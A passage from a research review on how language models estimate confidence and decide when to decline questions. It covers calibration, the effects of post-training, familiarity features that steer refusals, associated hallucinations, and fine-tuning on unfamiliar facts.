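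P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is in general more than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different text and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was only five to seven percentage points higher on the questions it could answer than on those only the other could. This small difference is discouraging because, on a partly known subject, a signal needs to track the particular model's gaps.

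*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the median confidence stated by small open models was between 80% and 100% in every combination of model and test, whatever the model's size. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards this nearly constant confidence. This may explain some of the improvement with size found in earlier work. Better calibration of this kind need not make the stated confidence any more useful for choosing which questions to decline.

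The same work shows that a correction fitted to one kind of question can fail on another. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best constant was 0.97 on school science questions, which is almost no correction, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with misleading wrong options.

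Michael and colleagues tested 11 larger models, including the 2025 models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

One of the six sets, LifeEval, shows the effect clearly. It gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and asks the model to guess their age at death and state the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared these stated chances with official US life tables. Models stated a 34% chance of being within 1 year, when the true chance was about 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when it was 92%. Between these two ranges, stated confidence rose only about 0.56 points for each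 point the true chance rose.

On LifeEval, training to reason seemed to matter more than size. Reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037 and chat models 0.150, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. In one family of chat models, Llama 3.1, the error was higher at 70 billion parameters (0.185) than at 8 billion (0.142). The test mostly measures whether a model can estimate odds, so a good score does not mean that the model can tell which facts it lacks.

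Larger models are not reliably better at using probability words either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank these words much as people do but assign them inflated probabilities, and larger models did not consistently correct this. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studied generated text instead of answers. It compared how random a model's own writing is with how well the model predicts human writing. The mismatch shrank slowly with size, roughly as size to the power −0.10 for stories and −0.33 for computer code. At those rates, making a model ten times larger would reduce the mismatch by about a fifth for stories and about half for code.

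The effect of model size also depends on the signal. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) seemed to improve in larger models, while the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### What post-training changes

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains an influential early comparison of calibration before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites it as evidence that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training harms calibration, even when accuracy improves. Post-training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

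Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2022, along with a partial remedy. They explain that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward, which makes its probabilities too extreme. Their model looked badly calibrated after RLHF, but temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that constant turns probabilities of 95% and 5% into about 76% and 24%. Such rescaling mostly keeps answers in the same order, so RLHF seems to have distorted the size of the probabilities more than their ranking. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no rescaling could repair.

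A 2026 experiment suggests that it can. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, started from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained separate copies of it on the same maths problems by three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate correct solutions by a larger model.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for right final answers.
- On-policy distillation let the model write its own solutions and trained its probabilities for each next token to match those of the larger model.

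They then measured how well confidence ranked problems before the model began to reason. For this they used the model's probabilities for its first token, and they counted a problem as solved if the most common answer among many attempts was right. To test confidence after reasoning, they compared an ordinary majority vote over all the attempts with a vote among only the most confident tenth. If confidence is useful, the second vote should be more accurate. The averages over four sets of problems were:

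| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts voting | Accuracy, most confident tenth voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was worse than guessing, because the model was more confident on problems it went on to fail. Temperature scaling could not fix this, since the confidence scores ranked the problems in the wrong order. The signal still held information, and reversing it would have given an AUROC of 0.68, the best of the four. But a developer would have to discover that it was reversed, and with a threshold applied in the usual direction, the model would decline the wrong problems.

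The same model's confidence was most useful after it had finished reasoning, and relying on it then raised accuracy by 5.4 points. With on-policy distillation, confidence was instead most informative at the start, and later in the reasoning the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. A system that declines questions should therefore measure confidence at the point where it is informative for that particular model, which may be before or after the model reasons.

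The results come from one fairly small model and only from mathematics, where faulty reasoning can cause errors as well as missing knowledge. Li and colleagues also measured how well confidence ranks problems or solutions, which they call calibration, and not how closely confidence matches accuracy.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning could restore well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B, a model whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data included questions about whether an answer was right, which may explain why fine-tuning helped here but not in the experiment by Li and colleagues. For tasks that require a written answer, the model learned from its own correct solutions. This raised its accuracy on school maths problems from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

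Li and colleagues don't separate known, partly known and unknown questions, and neither do Kadavath and colleagues in their RLHF check. Li and colleagues report results by problem set, but a harder set isn't necessarily a less well-known one. Neither study can therefore show whether post-training damages confidence most where knowledge is partial. A later section covers how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects fabrication.

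### Whether models use confidence when they decline

A developer can use separate software to apply a threshold to a confidence signal. When a chatbot itself writes "I don't know", it is less clear whether confidence is involved, because the model could be reacting to the topic or wording of the question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and three other models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

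The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first had to answer all of them and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability of each chosen option and corrected it with temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer.

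GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first round predicted which ones. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to decline as to answer. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a threshold of 77% is best when a wrong answer loses about 3.3 points. But GPT-4o shifted gradually from declining to answering, as a rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by only about 12 percentage points. The 77% figure depends on the cautious prompt, the multiple-choice format and the corrected probabilities, so it is not a general threshold for GPT-4o.

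GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would decline to answer much better than the question's wording, the amount of relevant text a search could find, or the question's difficulty. Once the researchers knew its confidence on an attempt, difficulty added almost nothing to their prediction. They measured difficulty as the share of 20 further runs in which GPT-4o chose the right option, with the options reordered each time. This is close to a measure of knowledge level, although lucky guesses are common with four options. However, they used difficulty as a control and did not compare abstention on known and partly known questions.

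Using confidence did not make GPT-4o good at choosing which questions to decline. For every 1,000 questions, the option to decline cut wrong answers by 63%, from 363 to 134, and right answers by 53%, from 637 to 300, so accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

GPT-4o's confidence signal seems to have been much better than its choices about when to answer. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its corrected confidence. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, more than 90% of GPT-4o's answers would have been right had it answered the same number of questions but chosen them by a strict confidence cut-off. It missed most of that benefit because its choices followed its confidence too loosely.

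To test whether confidence causes declining or only predicts it, the researchers also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They recorded its internal activity on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They averaged the activity for each group, then added the difference between the averages to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of these questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

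The researchers estimate that about two thirds of this effect came from shifts in confidence between the answers and the option to decline, and about a quarter from a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence. The evidence is slightly circular, because they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The change they made may therefore partly be a direct push towards or away from declining.

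The experiment also shows that changing how cautious a model is can do little for its accuracy when the confidence signal is weak. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62. It answered 33.5% of the questions when most cautious and 93% when least cautious, yet accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

In a last test, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold between 0 and 100%. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o decline more often, and the answers it still gave were more accurate. But when its corrected confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%, even though it should have answered. Gemma mostly ignored the same instruction until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the one that worked best. Stating a penalty or threshold in the question can therefore move a model in the right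 direction without making it decline at the right point.

The researchers also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". In all four models, this rating helped predict whether the model declined, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities of the options. The rating was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so models may decline partly based on a less accurate signal when a better one is available.

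## Checking whether confidence follows the fact or the familiar name

A model can recognise a name without having the fact a user asks for. If it declines mainly when it doesn't recognise the name, it will answer questions about familiar subjects whether or not it has the facts. This is the leading explanation from research on models' internal workings for why partial knowledge would make abstention hard.

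A signal that depends only on the name has the same value for every question about that person or place, so a model that relies on it must answer them all or decline them all. This is the blanket policy described earlier, which performs worst on subjects the model partly knows.

Ordinary tests can miss this problem. Suppose a model gets nine of ten questions right about one subject and one of ten about another, and its confidence is 0.9 for every answer about the first subject and 0.1 for every answer about the second. These scores are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 answers. But if we compare only answers about the same subject, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. We can check directly whether confidence follows the fact by asking several questions about each subject and computing AUROC within subjects. The studies below did not do this, so their evidence is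 indirect.

### How recognising a name can switch off abstention

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a recognition signal inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a single recognisable concept.

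The researchers had Gemma complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. To find features for known names, they took the share of known names that activated each feature and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. The one for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

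To test whether these features affect abstention, the researchers strengthened them in the chat version of Gemma while it read 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent details about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added signal was about twice the size of the model's normal internal state, so the experiment is stronger evidence that these features can affect abstention than that they usually do.

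Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, before chat training taught it to decline. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to a new behaviour. The features also affect recall. Some of the model's attention heads copy facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name, even for known names.

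The experiment cannot show what happens with partial knowledge, because the researchers discarded names for which the model got exactly one fact right and counted a name as known even if the model got two facts right and several wrong. The known-name feature may therefore be active even when the model lacks many facts about the subject.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active unless features for familiar names suppress it. It answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whose name it does not recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

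The same failure can happen without any intervention. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers. The Karpathy answer is what the hypothesis predicts for a partly known subject, since the model named a paper from the right field but not by the right person.

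This is a case study of a handful of prompts, and some of its tests failed. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work were large compared with the features' normal activity. The weaker activity for Karpathy suggests that recognition comes in degrees, so a stricter cut-off might have prevented that error.

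More detailed evidence comes from a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, changed its internal activity by the method Kumaran and colleagues used for confidence, this time with the difference between well-known Polish athletes and obscure or invented ones. Adding the difference pushes the model towards familiarity, and subtracting it pushes the model towards unfamiliarity. With 42 athletes in each group, the model declined this often:

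| Athletes | No change | Pushed towards familiar | Pushed towards unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

Refusals rose or fell steadily with the strength of the push. When pushed towards familiarity, the model wrote fluent biographies of athletes who do not exist. Pushes of the same size in random directions never made the model decline, and strong ones turned its output into gibberish. But the researcher changed the model's activity at every word, so the result shows that familiarity can control refusal in Gemma-4-12B but does not prove that it normally does.

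### Familiarity is easier to read than correctness

Relying on familiarity can mislead a model when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the facts about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both familiarity and factual knowledge in Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The July 2026 study used athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones in each category. The models had to say in one sentence who or what each name referred to.

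Before the model wrote anything, Brzezinka measured how concentrated its activity was. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and the inverse participation ratio is Σ pᵢ². The ratio is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity and 1/n if n neurons contribute equally. The better of this ratio and the entropy of the same shares separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every field and at every model size. Famous and obscure real names were just as easy to separate, so the odd spelling of invented names cannot explain the result. Choosing the best layer and measure after seeing the data inflates such figures, but the same procedure on shuffled labels rarely scored above about 0.71.

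To measure factual knowledge, Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another language model judge them:

| Model size | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | All five answers right, strict judge | All five answers right, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
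| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it could reliably describe very few of the famous ones. Small models typically identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict judge also rejected some answers because a length limit had cut them off, which is one reason for the lenient count.

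Brzezinka then tested whether a model's internal activity could separate the famous athletes it described correctly from those it got wrong. A trained classifier gave inconsistent results, with an AUROC of 0.93 on the largest model but only 0.58 in one test of the smallest, which was lower than its score on shuffled labels. The 0.93 comes from only nine athletes with errors and 33 without. Samples this small can show that correctness was harder to detect than familiarity, but not that it is undetectable. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of up to 0.87, but on an easier test that included obscure and invented athletes.

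Results from Gemma 2 give some reason to think a model's confidence can follow the fact. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. In a small chat model, the best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Familiarity may still account for part of the AUROC, because a model is likely to get most answers about unknown names wrong.

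Familiarity is a reasonable guide to how much a model knows about a subject when subjects range from obscure to famous. For the graded study, Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish names, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. The largest Bielik model answered 6% of questions correctly at the lowest level and 68% at the highest. A classifier trained only to tell real names from invented ones predicted which real names the model would mostly get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76. It still helped to predict errors after controlling for page views and the type of name. Brzezinka asked only one question about each name, so the study could not test whether any signal showed which facts about a subject the model was missing.

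The graded study also distinguishes familiarity from fame. A similar classifier's scores correlated with page views in the Bielik models (0.35 to 0.57 on average), but barely in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 (at most 0.11). Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. What a model recognises seems to depend on its own training text, and page views are only a rough substitute for that.

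A model's stated confidence also seems to distinguish famous subjects from obscure ones better than it distinguishes facts the model knows from facts it doesn't. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models 100 questions about very famous subjects and 100 about very obscure ones, and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Models typically gave 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Within the obscure group, confidence was essentially uncorrelated with page views (−0.005). Ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the answer beforehand, but this correlation (0.134) explains only about 2% of their variation.

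Confidence showed no link with fame, but all 100 obscure subjects came from the very bottom of the range, so their page views may have differed too little for a link to appear. The weak link between confidence and knowledge is also hard to interpret, because the models rated their confidence after seeing a document that contradicted the right answer. In one version of the test, they had to answer from the document alone, so their rating measured confidence in the document.

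Across famous and obscure subjects together, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence ratings correlated about equally with fame (0.38) and knowledge (0.39). GPT-4o's ratings correlated more with fame (0.31) than with knowledge (0.21). Confidence based mainly on fame may therefore be a weakness of particular models that training could correct.

### Errors that resemble recall

Some false answers draw on things the model has learned about a person. Barack Obama's name often appears with Chicago. A model that has learned this link may answer correctly that he worked there, and wrongly that he was born there. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang and colleagues call the wrong answer an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination is a guess with little connection to the name, such as giving Portland as the birthplace of someone the model knows nothing about.

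To tell the two apart, they put 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B. When an answer was wrong, they blocked attention from the name so that the model could not use it to produce the answer. They then measured how much the probabilities of the possible next words changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If the change was larger than the average change for right answers, they counted the error as an associated hallucination. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

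The researchers then tested how well common signals separated each kind of error from right answers. For LLaMA, the AUROC values were:

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Internal state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

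The first three signals used classifiers trained on labelled answers. Agreement between five sampled answers showed a similar gap, 0.62 against 0.84. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal state mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and gives little indication of whether the result is true.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted errors. They classed errors as associated hallucinations if they depended on the name as strongly as right answers do, so a signal based on attention to the name was bound to detect them poorly. This rule probably also favoured confident errors, because blocking the name can shift the probabilities further when they are concentrated on one answer. That would make the answer's probability less useful too. The result still shows that a substantial group of errors is hard to detect, but the exact figures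 depend on where the researchers set the cutoff.

Associated hallucinations made up 1% of LLaMA's answers about the least viewed people and 14% of its answers about the most viewed, while unassociated hallucinations fell from 94% to 34%. The total number of errors fell by about half, but the share that resembled recall rose from about 1% to 29%. LLaMA got only 52% of the questions about the most viewed people right, so it had partial knowledge of them as a group. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it suggests that errors are harder to detect when a model knows more about the subject. However, most errors about the most viewed people were easy to detect.

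The researchers also trained LLaMA to refuse questions it had answered wrongly, in two separate runs. Each run used 1,000 right answers to keep and 1,000 errors to replace with refusals. The model refused 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% after training on associated ones. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 29.5% of the questions it had been able to answer and 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations, so it had not learned to tell these two groups apart.

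A rough calculation shows what this could mean for different subjects. Suppose the model from the first run refused each kind of question at the same rate whatever the person's fame. Then its mistakes, as a share of all questions, would be:

| Mistake | Least viewed people | Most viewed people |
|---|---|---|
| False answers given | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| Right answers withheld | 1.5% | 15.3% |
| Total | 19.1% | 31.5% |

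False answers would be about equally common in both groups. But the model would make more mistakes overall on the people it partly knew, because it would refuse many more questions it could have answered correctly. A test that counted only hallucinations would not detect this difference. The calculation is only an illustration, since refusal rates may well change with fame.

### Popular answers and strong associations

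A familiar name is not the only possible source of false confidence. The wrong answer itself may be familiar, or the model may have often seen it together with the name. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, studied this with questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured popularity by the number of language editions of Wikipedia that cover something. When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered wrongly, the median popularity of the answers was:

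| Question | True answer | ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 |
| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplace of a player | 75 | 186 |

Wrong birthplaces were usually large, well-known cities, and the model repeatedly named the same few. For songs, the difference in fame was small, and the typical wrong film director was less famous than the true one. Ni and colleagues report that most wrong answers were either more popular than the true answer or appeared more often alongside the subject. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if each comparison were an independent coin toss, 75% of wrong answers would meet at least one of the two conditions.

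Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the subject and the answer. After the researchers accounted for the popularity of each, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. The subject's own popularity was barely correlated with confidence, at 0.06 and 0.01. For birthplaces, the correlation with shared articles was only 0.04, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and the city the model named. The correlations were weaker in most of the other models. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

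These results suggest that a name's link to a particular answer can matter more than whether the model recognises the name. Cheang and colleagues explain associated hallucinations in the same way. Measuring confidence over many questions about one partly known person would help to decide between the two explanations. If recognition is responsible, the model should be equally willing to answer every question about a familiar person, whereas if associations are responsible, its confidence should depend on the question. It might confidently but wrongly give Chicago as Obama's birthplace, because Chicago is strongly linked to his name, but be less sure of a fact for which no answer has such a link. Some gaps in its knowledge would then be easy to detect and others very hard.

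Associations can also help catch errors, because right answers usually have even stronger links with the subject than wrong ones do. When Ni and colleagues added measures of popularity and association to the models' confidence estimates, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.25, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

### Refusals that familiarity does not explain

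Some models have a clear familiarity signal but almost never act on it. Brzezinka examined 2,520 answers from the four Bielik models about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and found two refusals. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B, given the same instruction, refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones. Recognition affects abstention only if training has connected the two, and that connection seems almost absent in Bielik.

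The graded study found the same in other models. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models (PLLuM is another Polish family) never declined in 1,600 answers each. Qwen3-14B got most of its answers wrong for 97% of the real names, including nearly all of the obscure ones. A model that never declines gives the most false answers where it knows least, so the hypothesis can hold only for models that have learned to decline on unfamiliar subjects.

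Gemma-4-12B has learned to do so, and it behaves with famous Polish athletes much as the hypothesis predicts. It refused all five times for only seven of the 42 athletes, and the strict judge accepted all five answers for only seven. That leaves at least 28 for whom it neither always refused nor always answered correctly. The strict judge somewhat exaggerates the problem, but the model was clearly more willing to answer about these athletes than its knowledge justified.

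Even in Gemma-4-12B, familiarity does not account for every refusal. Brzezinka found that the model declined 52% to 64% of the time on real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time on real cities, which suggests that it is especially cautious about describing people. It also declined more often on obscure athletes than on invented ones, the opposite of what familiarity alone would predict, but with 42 athletes in each group, that difference could be chance.

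Among the obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity signal barely predicted which ones the model would refuse to describe, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Activity in later layers predicted these refusals much better, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Pushing against a refusal direction in one of those layers cut refusals on these athletes from 73% to 36%. That direction was nearly unrelated to the familiarity signal, so a developer could make this model more or less cautious without changing which names it recognises.

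## Fine-tuning on new facts without making fabrication more likely

Many researchers suspect that teaching a model correct answers it does not know also teaches it to make answers up. In the main experiment on this question, long training on unfamiliar facts led to more false answers, even about facts the model had known before. Brief training did almost no harm. The experiment did not measure how confident the false answers were.

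### Where the conjecture comes from

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed the idea in an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The news site The Decoder reported his argument with two examples. Fine-tuning a model to answer that the genre of *Star Wars* is science fiction encourages it to use its knowledge, if it already knows the genre. But if the model never learned the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, fine-tuning it to answer "Solo" encourages it to give a name without knowing the right one.

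Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two things that may happen when a model is trained on an answer it does not know. It may memorise that question and answer, which is harmless but does not help with other questions, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning for questions that rely on the model's own knowledge, because invented answers will usually be wrong and score badly.

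Leo Gao had made a more general argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. "Behaviour cloning" means training a model to imitate human demonstrations. A person who knows a fact states it plainly, and a model that imitates the person without knowing the fact will state a guess just as plainly. If h is the information that the person has and the model lacks, the model learns to produce text x with probability

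P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

This is equivalent to picking a value of h at random, weighted by the probability the model assigns it, and then writing as though that value were established. Conversely, if the person knows less than the model, the model learns to imitate the person's ignorance.

Readers raised two objections under Goldberg's post. One was that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a model, so it might add the missing fact instead of teaching the model to fabricate. The other was that models in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than they did before it or after reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. The InstructGPT result counts against the conjecture only if it covers questions answered from memory, because Goldberg's argument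 does not apply when the prompt supplies the facts.

### Learning new facts slowly, then losing old ones

Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, using the four categories described earlier, from HighlyKnown to Unknown. They built training sets of about 6,000 questions with correct answers and varied the share that was Unknown. They trained the model for up to 50 passes through each set, by which point it answered every training question correctly. They then tested it on different questions.

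These training sets contained no abstentions, and the model answered every test question, so any drop in accuracy meant more false answers. The researchers therefore use accuracy as a proxy for the hallucination rate, although it does not distinguish a confident fabrication from a weak guess.

The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. When half the training examples were Unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at the peak and 38.8% after 50 passes.

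Larger shares of Unknown examples lowered accuracy however long training lasted. But because all the sets were the same size, more Unknown examples also meant fewer known ones. To separate the two causes, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained on what was left. With early stopping, deleting them made almost no difference, so the Unknown examples had neither helped nor hurt. After 50 passes, the models trained without them were more accurate, and the advantage grew with the share deleted. Models trained only on known examples lost very little accuracy between their peak and the fiftieth pass, so long training alone does not explain the damage.

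A simple equation describes the pattern. If K and U are the known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set, then test accuracy in percent is roughly

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

When half the examples in a set are Unknown, a model that learns them all therefore loses about 8.3 × 0.5, or 4 points, from the Unknown half. This is close to the 4.2 points the model actually lost between its peak and the end of training.

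The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For the seven kinds that the researchers had kept out of the training data, the two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. Learning where an unfamiliar place is could thus make the model worse at naming a company's founder, though the effect was less than half as large as on the kinds of question it was trained on.

The experiment used one model, from 2023, and only short answers, but Gekhman and colleagues cite some support from other work. Ghosal and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. Ren and colleagues (2024) got similar results with multiple-choice questions and shorter training, but compared only sets that were entirely known or entirely unknown. The developers of Llama 3 also matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

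### Partly known facts as training data

If unfamiliar facts are harmful, the safest training data might seem to be facts the model knows perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training on one category at a time, with sets of equal size. They also trained on a natural mixture of all four categories. The table gives accuracy on the test questions:

| Training set | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes | MaybeKnown questions, 50 passes |
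|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

MaybeKnown examples, which the model got right under some prompts but not others, were the most useful. With early stopping, training on them instead of HighlyKnown examples raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions hardly changed. A plausible reason is that the model already answers HighlyKnown questions correctly, so training on them corrects little, while MaybeKnown examples give it practice recalling facts it has learned but does not reliably produce.

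WeaklyKnown facts are also partly known, but when a model was trained on them, its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.0% with early stopping to 73.5% after 50 passes. Whether a partly known fact is good training data therefore seems to depend on how well the model knows it.

The experiment supports using partly known facts to make a model more accurate, but it does not show whether they make the model better at choosing when to answer. If each error loses one point, the improvement on MaybeKnown questions raises the model's score from about 0.2 to 0.4 points per question. But the same model got 99% of Unknown questions wrong, and its training had not taught it to decline them.

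Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to build on this result in *Gradual Learning* by training in two stages. They sorted about 169,000 questions into the same four categories and trained only on the MaybeKnown ones until test accuracy peaked. They then sorted the questions again using the trained model. In the second stage, they trained on all the questions that were now MaybeKnown, including some that had been WeaklyKnown or Unknown, and on a 20% sample of the HighlyKnown ones to limit forgetting.

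| Model | Before training | After one stage | After two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 29.9% | 33.0% | 33.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 31.6% | 39.2% | 39.6% |

The second stage added less than one percentage point, and further rounds with Qwen2 added nothing. The paper also reports that the second stage increased the gain in HighlyKnown training questions by 24%, but those include questions the model had trained on.

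Facts that were not in the first training set also changed category. With Qwen2, about 11% of the WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown. Much of this could be chance, because about 5% moved up when the researchers sorted the questions twice with no training in between. Some of the rest may have moved up because training made the model better at recalling facts in general.

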